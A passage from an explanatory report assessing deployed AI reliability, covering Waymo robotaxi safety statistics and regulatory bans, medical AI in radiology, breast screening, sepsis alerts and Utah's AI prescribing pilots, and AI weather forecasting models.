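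Brooks also published forecasts, mostly in the form "no earlier than" some year. Such a forecast can be proved wrong only if the event happens early. In 2018 he wrote that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like one, though he still doesn't count it as fully driverless because people help the cars remotely. His forecast about expansion has held up better. He had said that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. By mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he judged that forecast correct ahead of the deadline, because Waymo was on course for about ten cities and he could not see it reaching 50 in 2027.

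So the executives were wrong about the date, and Brooks was roughly right about the country but too pessimistic about the best city. For a few months the sceptics seemed to have won. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) describes how they were puzzled by the robotaxis in San Francisco, then felt vindicated when the authorities ordered cars off the streets. The order applied to Cruise's fleet. Waymo's cars stayed, and they drove about 39 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024.

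### Why the last failures take so long to remove

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who led the computer-vision team for Tesla's driver-assistance software until 2022, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that each nine takes about the same amount of work as the one before. He said the team got through perhaps two or three nines in his five years at Tesla. Karpathy has also described a half-hour ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in 2013, during which the driver never had to intervene. The public could not hire a driverless Waymo until 2020, and then only in Phoenix.

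Engineers fix the common failures of driverless cars first. The remaining ones are rare and have little to do with each other. One might be caused by a flooded street, another by a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a load sticking out of the back of a lorry. Fixing any one of them barely changes the overall failure rate.

Failures also take longer to find as they become rarer. If a car fails once every 100 miles, its engineers will have 100 failures to study after 10,000 miles. If it fails once every 100,000 miles, they need 10 million miles to collect as many. With a test fleet of fixed size, each additional nine of reliability would take ten times as long as the last. Karpathy's rule that each nine takes equal effort is therefore fairly optimistic, because it can hold only if the fleet, or the use of simulation, grows about as fast as failures become rarer. Narayanan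 and Kapoor pointed out that safety limits the size of the fleet.

A rough calculation shows how this could mislead people who had seen a good demonstration. Suppose a demonstration car needs rescuing once every 10 miles. American drivers had one death per 92 million miles in 2013, which is about seven nines better. At Tesla's pace of two or three nines every five years, closing that gap would take 12 to 17 years. Ford and Lyft, which made forecasts in 2016 for 2021, were in effect assuming that only two or three nines were left. The calculation is crude, since most rescues would not have prevented a death and other companies may improve at a different pace. But it suggests that a company starting with that car in 2016 would match human drivers in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Google had started seven years earlier.

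### How many miles it takes to prove a car safe

Even a developer whose cars were as safe as human drivers would struggle to prove it. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate this.

Suppose the cars kill people at a rate of λ per mile. The chance of seeing no deaths in n miles is then e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, the developer needs to drive so far that a deathless record would have had at most a 5% chance at that rate. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives

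n = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ

In 2013, the death rate with human drivers was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles, and with two deaths it would rise to about 580 million.

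This shows only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are better takes much longer, because a small difference between the rates of two rare events is hard to distinguish from chance. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars killed 20% fewer people per mile than human drivers, a developer would need 5 billion miles of driving for a 50% chance of demonstrating it and 11 billion for an 80% chance. They concluded that nobody could "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale, and that some uncertainty would remain whatever other tests developers used.

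Police reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the number of deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars were no worse than human drivers on this measure.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the distance in RAND's first calculation. This doesn't settle the question of deaths, because Waymo publishes deaths together with serious injuries. It reports about three such crashes, compared with the 58 it would have expected from human drivers. That difference is very large, but it doesn't show how many people a larger fleet would kill. The figure of 1.09 is also a national average that includes freeways and country roads, while almost all of Waymo's miles have been on city streets.

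Waymo also kept changing the software over those years, so different versions drove the miles. The miles are good evidence that the average version was safe, but weaker evidence about the latest one, which might handle a cyclist better or a flooded road worse.

### How the comparison with human drivers works

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Over 271.3 million miles, that means roughly 180 crashes instead of about 1,020. With this many crashes, chance could move the 82% by only about three percentage points either way, so any serious doubt about the reduction has to concern the crash rate given for human drivers.

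Waymo's researchers estimate the human crash rate from police crash records and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. They raise that rate because the federal road-safety agency estimates that people never report 32% of injury crashes to the police. They also weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there, since dense districts have more crashes than quiet ones. For Waymo, they count every crash in which its car was moving in traffic and someone alleged an injury, whoever was at fault.

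The adjustment for unreported crashes affects the comparison less than the weighting does. Even if human drivers had reported every injury, their rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo's own injury rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 across cities, but its estimate for human drivers ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. About 500 of the 840 injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided are in San Francisco.

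The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' own accounts of 977 incidents involving automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. Two of the three had to agree. They judged that 22% of the crashes in their final sample might meet that standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no driver.

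| | Waymo's analysis | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Through June 2026 | 2021–2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

The two methods' estimates of how often human drivers injure someone differ by a factor of about 2.5. Their estimates for Waymo differ by almost the same factor, so both methods show about the same reduction relative to human drivers. Teoh and colleagues also found 68% fewer crashes overall. In their data, human drivers cause slightly fewer injury crashes per mile in the San Francisco area than in Phoenix, because the researchers averaged over the whole urban area, including suburbs. These findings support Waymo's overall result but suggest caution about its percentages for single cities.

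Teoh and colleagues list several reasons why the gap may overstate how well the software drives. Nearly half of the Waymos in these crashes were empty, so they had fewer occupants who could be hurt. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it may still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. The findings may not hold for other companies or new places. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for its competitors. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the cars were safer "on a limited scale".

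Deaths are again too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Human drivers in the study were in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles, a rate that would produce 1.1 over Waymo's 50 million. Waymo had none, but cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. The evidence improves as the cars drive more miles, as crashes with cyclists show. Teoh and colleagues had only three Waymo crashes involving a cyclist, so their estimate of Waymo's rate, 1.2 times the human one, had a range from 0.4 to 3.7. Waymo's larger data include nine injury crashes with cyclists, against 65 expected for human drivers.

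### What let the cars onto the streets

Waymo started driving before it had solved every rare situation, and avoided many of them by choosing where to drive. Its cars used only city streets that the company had already mapped in detail, and they stayed off freeways until November 2025. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* shows that Waymo's California permit covered little more than the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and Los Angeles until that month. The safety figures come from five areas with hardly any snow, though Waymo now also operates in Denver.

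The other solution was to have people help the cars. Brooks describes staff who look at images from a stuck car's cameras and send it an instruction, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers earn around $20 for jobs like closing a door that a passenger left open. Brooks once stood in front of an empty Waymo three times to stop it squeezing past a lorry unloading a nine-foot pallet outside his house. It eventually turned round, he presumes because someone at Waymo told it to. The companies don't publish how often people intervene. Brooks says it is commonly believed to be every few miles, and he expects the rate to determine whether the business makes money.

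A driverless car's software doesn't need to handle every situation if it recognises the ones it can't handle, as with the handwritten invoices. The car can then stop and request remote help, which causes a delay but avoids a possible crash.

Remote human help can fail when many cars need it at once, even if there are enough staff for scattered problems. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars normally treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, which in practice means checking with people less often.

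### Why regulators stop cars with a good record

Two American driverless car programmes shut down after crashes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. General Motors, Cruise's owner, shut the service down for good in December 2024.

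Neither crash could establish a failure rate. Part of Cruise's failure was a lack of candour, which mileage figures would not have captured. But its software had also responded to a collision by driving on, a fault that every car in the fleet might share.

Waymo's trouble on freeways also came from rare events. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, published at the launch in November 2025, quotes co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Most freeway miles are simple, but cars occasionally meet lane closures and police operations, and mistakes happen at high speed. Waymo paused the service after six months, in May 2026, because cars had driven into construction zones, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The company recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June, which for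 a robotaxi generally means a software update, and returned to the freeways in July.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get round highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and the video spread widely. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. The company then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerned officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already installed the fix. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on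 a remedy.

There were no collisions or injuries in the construction zones, but the DMV imposed the ban because cars kept entering places where people were working, which it called an "imminent hazard to public safety". It will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault. The ban covers only the kind of driving that had gone wrong, so Waymo can still use ordinary streets.

In July, Smart Cities Dive quoted Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, as saying that regulators should rely on data from millions of miles and not overreact to a single viral video. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, but the rate per mile has been falling.

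Adkins's objection is reasonable for average safety but weaker for freeways. Waymo's 82% figure covers only city streets, so it doesn't show that the DMV ignored a record of freeway safety. Human drivers' mistakes are also mostly independent, whereas the same software drives every Waymo, and three of them made the same error in the same place. Waiting for deaths would be cruel and also slow, because even if Waymo drove all its current mileage on freeways, it would need more than a year without a death to reach RAND's 275 million miles. Incidents such as a car driving past workers behind a closure give a much earlier warning.

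Waymo's fixes have not always lasted, either. The DMV noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had made corrections for the same problem in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Federal investigators have since reopened the matter, and most of the violations they are examining came after the recall update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A fix for the closures or buses that engineers have seen may not work for the next one, which is the difficulty Karpathy described.

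Remote help, at least as Brooks describes it, could not have caught these errors because it works only if the car stops and requests it. One passenger whose Waymo drove into a construction zone in May told CBS News that the car sped up. Avoiding ordinary collisions improves Waymo's average record, but regulators seem to care most about cases where the software makes high-confidence errors near people on foot.

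### How much driving this is

Waymo (2026) had counted 220 million driverless miles by the end of March, so its cars drove about 50 million in the following three months. Americans drive around 3.2 trillion miles a year, so at that pace Waymo accounts for roughly one mile in 16,000, or 0.006%. Its mileage would have to double more than seven times to reach 1% of the total.

The freeway ban was a small test of how much passengers depend on driverless taxis. Within days, passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin lost freeway rides that some had been using for a year. Engadget expected Waymo trips to be longer and possibly more expensive than Uber or Lyft trips. Passengers could switch because those services still have human drivers, and most Americans have their own cars. If the whole Waymo fleet vanished, San Francisco would lose a popular taxi service,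 but for now Waymos stopping in junctions during an emergency are a greater risk to the city. Losing the fleet could become the greater risk if driverless taxis became so cheap that human taxi drivers left the trade or residents gave up their cars.

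## Medicine: reading scans, warning of sepsis and prescribing

Accuracy has been a poor guide to which medical AI spreads and which jobs it changes. Hundreds of American hospitals switched on a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, about three years before an outside team showed that it missed two thirds of cases. California, by contrast, took Waymo's cars off its freeways after mistakes that injured nobody. AI that reads scans fairly well has displaced very few radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans.

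### What happened to the radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" (*Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*, The Star, 2025). He said it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

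The ten years are now up. By February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 1,041 of them for radiology, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Yet American radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, and official projections show their employment growing by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Hospitals are also short of technologists to operate the scanners. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, puts the shortage in the San Francisco Bay Area alone at 600.

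The number of authorised devices overstates how much AI does in radiology, because authorisation lets a company sell a product but doesn't show that hospitals use it.

Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together, with AI making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient", according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

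The economist Joshua Gans, who was present in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction about accuracy from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was too early but not absurd. Álvaro Palazón, a radiologist in Alicante, says that AI now reads emergency chest and bone X-rays about as well as a general radiologist, though not as well as a radiologist who specialises in them (quoted in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*).

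The advice was much worse, because doctors take so long to train. One physician who wrote about Hinton's forecast in The New Republic was a third-year undergraduate when Hinton made it, and was only in the second year of specialist training when Hinton won the Nobel Prize in 2024. If medical schools had followed the advice, hospitals would now have even fewer radiologists, when they are already short of them.

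Better software did not lead to fewer radiologists, partly because radiologists also examine patients, make diagnoses and write reports. Even software that read images perfectly would speed up only part of their work, and a hospital with a long enough queue would still need all its radiologists.

AI also lengthens the queue of scans waiting for a report. Some tools let MRI machines produce a good picture from fewer measurements, so hospitals can scan more patients in a day. José Luis del Cura, a former president of the Spanish radiologists' society, told Xataka that AI diagnostic tools have often increased the demand for reports. Palazón thinks AI currently creates more work than it saves. On chest X-rays, for example, it tends to flag a nipple as a possible tumour, which a doctor then has to rule out.

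Good results in one hospital also don't guarantee good results in another, which has different machines and patients. The clearest evidence comes from the sepsis alert, which analyses patient records, not images. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the same product ranged from worse than chance to strong. A hospital would need radiologists to test the software on its own scans before it could do without them.

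Laws and payment rules also keep doctors involved. The European Union's AI Act treats diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires effective human oversight. In the United States, the doctor who signs is normally responsible for a mistake, and a hospital that removed the doctor would have to find someone else to take responsibility. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, pays for doctors' work patient by patient and has mostly treated software as part of the cost of another procedure, so hospitals have had little financial reason to let software read scans alone. In July 2026, Medicare proposed its first separate payment category for clinical software, covering 21 services from 2027, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

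These explanations are hard to tell apart because the past ten years fit both. If accuracy were the main obstacle, radiologists' jobs would become vulnerable as models improved. If the main obstacle were the rest of the job, or the question of who is responsible for mistakes, better image reading would change little.

### Breast screening in Sweden

AI can more easily take over some of the work in breast screening, because most of the task is reading images and many health services pay for each image to be read twice. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). MASAI, a large randomised trial, tested whether AI could make most of the second readings unnecessary.

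Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists, and later excluded 19 of them. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the software marking anything suspicious.

The hardest question for any screening programme is how many cancers it misses. The researchers followed the women to count interval cancers, meaning those that doctors diagnosed after a screening had missed them and before the next one, or within two years of the last. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January. The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported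 Mammography Screening*, and the two rows marked "about" follow from the published rates:

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 340 | about 260 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

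AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers without more false alarms, and radiologists did 44% less reading, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. The article's headline is misleading, since the AI group had fewer interval cancers, including fewer large ones (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59).

Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, which they defined in advance as no more than 20% more interval cancers. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could range from about a third fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial narrowly met its test, since the upper limit was just under 20%. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the study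 was too small to show that AI was better on this measure.

The improvement in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Screening found about 80 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have harmed the woman. One round of screening can't show how many there were of each kind.

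Having one radiologist read each mammogram instead of two would cut the reading by 50%. The 44% cut in MASAI implies that about one mammogram in eight still had two readers. The software therefore replaced the second radiologist for most women, and it could hardly save more work unless some mammograms had no human reader, which MASAI did not test.

MASAI is the strongest evidence so far that AI can become a routine part of a health service. This large randomised trial measured the cancers that screening missed, rather than only how often the software agreed with doctors. But it is a single trial in one country with an established screening programme, and AuntMinnieEurope described it as the only randomised trial of its kind to have reported results.

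Adopting this method could also make a screening service dependent on AI fairly quickly. If a service let its staffing fall in line with the reduced reading and the software were then switched off, the remaining radiologists would have almost 80% more to read, as the workload rose from 56% of its original level back to 100%. They could still screen women, but waiting lists would grow. Lund University, which ran the trial, notes that breast radiologists are already in short supply.

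### The sepsis alert

Doctors need to treat sepsis quickly, and its early signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient record software to many American hospitals, released a model that continually estimated each patient's risk and alerted staff when the risk was high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis alert on 27,697 patients at their own hospital. The alert missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to the summary in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who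 doesn't.

*Transforming sepsis management* gives a figure of about 109 alerts for each true case, while the 12% implies about eight flagged patients per true case. The figures differ because the 12% counts each patient once for the whole hospital stay, whereas the 109 applies if staff respond every time the score is high, looking for sepsis that will develop in the next few hours.

The first version was also flawed because it used whether the patient was receiving antibiotics as a clue. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected a decision that a doctor had just made.

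Epic released a revised version in 2022 that used a more flexible formula, addressed the faults researchers had identified, and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. With each version set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

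This is a real improvement, but the new version still produces several false alarms for every true one because sepsis is uncommon. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the results were best, 1.8% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis, and the model did not flag 96% of those without it. Among 10,000 such patients, the model would flag 108 of the 180 with sepsis and 393 of the 9,820 without it.

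The 60% figure is also generous. The new version gives no usable score in the first hour until a blood count comes back, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before then, who made up 10% to 30% of all cases, depending on the hospital. If they are counted as misses, the model caught only 42% to 54% of cases. Counting them all as misses may be too harsh, since many people who arrive with sepsis are obviously ill and don't need software to identify them.

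The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's settings could miss many patients or give its staff too many alarms. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model locally, but note that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so.

### Why failure did not keep the alert out

According to the strong counter-scenario, a product that misses two thirds of cases should not reach routine use. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that such products often do. They say that people debating AI in public, including many critics, assume that the systems work and then ask whether they are fair or dangerous.

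To test this assumption, they sorted 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 by what had gone wrong, using a database of AI controversies that journalists and others had compiled. Some systems attempted the impossible, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others had design faults, broke down in conditions their makers had not foreseen, or could never do what the sellers claimed. Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud falsely accused more than 20,000 people. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

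These cases all come from a list of controversies, so they can't show what share of AI systems fail. Many of the systems were also much simpler than today's models. But the paper does establish that systems with high failure rates can still go into production, and the sepsis alert helps explain why.

A hospital can't easily tell when the software has missed a case of sepsis, because a doctor eventually notices that the patient is ill and nobody records that the software gave no alert. False alarms are visible, but each one takes a nurse only a few minutes. To calculate the failure rate, someone has to go back through thousands of records and decide who had sepsis and when. As in the invoice example, the buyer also bears only part of the loss. The patient suffers most from a miss, just as Russell suffered more than the state of Michigan did from its software's accusation.

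Hidden failures are only part of the explanation. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results and three years after the revised version came out, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version, by Epic's count. The new version was in use at 95 organisations with 731 hospitals. New York's transport authority went ahead with facial recognition even after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%, according to Raji and colleagues. Buyers in these cases could have known about the failures, and some did. Switching takes effort, and hospitals are under pressure to have some form of sepsis screening because international guidelines strongly recommend it.

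So unnoticed failures of medical AI probably do more to keep bad systems in use than to prevent the adoption of good ones. Marcus expected errors to discourage customers who needed correct answers, but that can't happen if the customers never find out about the errors.

### Prescribing without a doctor in Utah

Utah is trying to measure the failures while its pilot runs. On 5 October 2026 the state let Nolla Health, a New York start-up, begin using AI to issue first-time acne prescriptions without a doctor writing them. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, calls it the first pilot of its kind.

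In Utah, adults with mild to moderate acne can use an app to photograph their face and answer health questions. The software scores the acne, chooses from eight creams and gels, and sends a prescription to a pharmacy. It refers unclear cases to a doctor. The app costs about $5 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a dermatologist visit, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Nolla says the average wait for a dermatologist in the state is 61 days and 11 counties have none, as KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* reports.

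Human review shrinks in three stages:

| Patients | What doctors review | When |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 400 | Every prescription | Afterwards |
| After 500 | A sample of at least 10% | Afterwards |

Reports differ on whether doctors draw the final sample weekly or monthly. Only the first stage can catch an error before it takes effect. After that, a doctor who finds a mistake can phone the patient, but the patient may already have used the cream.

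Nolla can move to the next stage only if the reviewing doctors agree with at least 95% of the prescriptions and the software misses no "hard stops", meaning patients who should not have the drug and should be sent to a doctor. Nolla says doctors agreed with the software more than 96% of the time in its own tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*.

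Utah's earlier pilot shows how hard it is to interpret agreement between software and doctors. Since January, software from the company Doctronic has been renewing existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including some for diabetes and depression. In the first five months it recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a second doctor looked at the disputed cases, the share that at least one doctor approved rose to 97%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. On a rule like Nolla's, Doctronic would fail at 91% and pass at 97%. The 97% figure is lenient because it counts a renewal as right if either of two doctors accepts it, but the 91% figure is strict because doctors also disagree with each other. Utah's regulators told the state's medical licensing board that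 reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with one another (State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*).

In April most of the board's members called for the state to suspend the renewal pilot, on which they had not been consulted before it began. The board's chair, Alan Smith, feared that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The state refused, pointing out that doctors were still approving every renewal. In a later update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence of benefits yet. Nolla met the board before launching, and a doctor the board chose will oversee its reviews.

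### What the reviews could detect

If doctors review n prescriptions and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/n, by the same calculation RAND applied to driverless cars. A hundred clean reviews rule out an error rate above 3%, and 500 rule out one above 0.6%. Ruling out more than one error in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Once doctors review only a tenth of the prescriptions, going from 500 reviews to 3,000 would require 25,000 more prescriptions. Nolla estimates that four times that many Utahns have acne at any one time, and the pilot lasts a year unless the state renews it.

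Reviewing a sample is even less effective at finding individual mistakes. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and one was dangerous, doctors who reviewed 10% of them would have a 90% chance of missing it.

The hard-stop rule targets the errors that matter most, but it can easily miss flawed software when the group is small. Suppose 2% of patients should not have the drug and the software fails to notice one in five of them. The first 100 patients would include about two hard stops, and the software would have a 64% chance of getting both right. Among 500 patients there would be about ten, and its chance of getting them all right would be only 11%. The second stage is therefore a much better test than the first, though by then the prescriptions have already gone out. Doctors who work from the same questionnaire as the software also can't notice a pregnancy or an allergy that the patient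 left out.

This is probably good enough for acne creams. Their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and some are already available without a prescription. A 0.6% rate of such errors could do less harm than a two-month wait. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the very high standards he thinks it would need to practise alone. But the standard ought to depend on the drug, and the eight that Utah allowed are among the prescription drugs with which mistakes do the least harm.

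The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also leaves some of the cost of errors with Nolla by forbidding it to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. The effect of this rule is uncertain because American courts have not yet decided who is responsible for an AI's prescribing errors, as the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

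The same review schedule would be riskier for stronger drugs. Doctronic's agreement has doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If one renewal in 1,000 were seriously harmful, there would be a 29% chance that the 1,250 reviewed included none. Nolla has said it is exploring birth control and would like to treat patients from the age of 13, and Utah has asked its licensing board to help evaluate about 40 further proposals.

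## Weather forecasting

Weather services can check every AI forecast against the weather that followed, usually within days, whereas doctors in Utah will eventually review about one in ten AI prescriptions. Being able to check every forecast is a large part of why AI went into routine use so quickly in weather forecasting, a public service that shipping, farming, power companies and emergency teams rely on. Of all the uses of AI so far, weather forecasting comes closest to what people mean when they predict that AI will underpin essential services.

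### How an AI weather model works

Weather services have long relied on physical models, which divide the atmosphere into boxes and solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture in each one, a few minutes of weather at a time. Jacob Carley, who leads an engineering team at the US National Weather Service, says in WVTF's *NOAA and the AI frontier* (2026) that these models can use tens of thousands of processors and that one global forecast takes about two and a half hours.

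Every forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) serves 35 countries and runs what many meteorologists regard as the best physical model. According to ECMWF (2025), the centre makes its analysis by combining its previous short-range forecast with around 60 million observations from satellites, planes, ships and weather stations.

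ECMWF's AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), starts from the same analysis but doesn't solve the equations. It learned from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining old observations with a physical model. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. AIFS takes in the state of the atmosphere at a given time and six hours earlier, at points about 30 km apart, and predicts the state six hours later. The training program compares this prediction with the reanalysis and adjusts the model to reduce the squared error. It repeats this 260,000 times, using weather from 1979 to 2022.

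To forecast ten days ahead, AIFS feeds each prediction back in and repeats the step 40 times. An error in an early step therefore affects all the later ones, much as an early mistake can spoil an AI agent's long task. ECMWF limits this by continuing the training on longer chains, which grow one step at a time from two steps to 12 (72 hours), so that the model learns to forecast from its own slightly wrong predictions.

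Training an AI model on chains of forecast steps visibly affects its errors. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) compared models from weather services on several continents. The German service's AI model was trained only on single three-hour steps, and its errors grew faster than those of the other AI models. The Chinese service's model was trained on forecasts of up to ten days and had the smallest errors beyond day seven, but it achieved this by leaving out detail that it couldn't predict.

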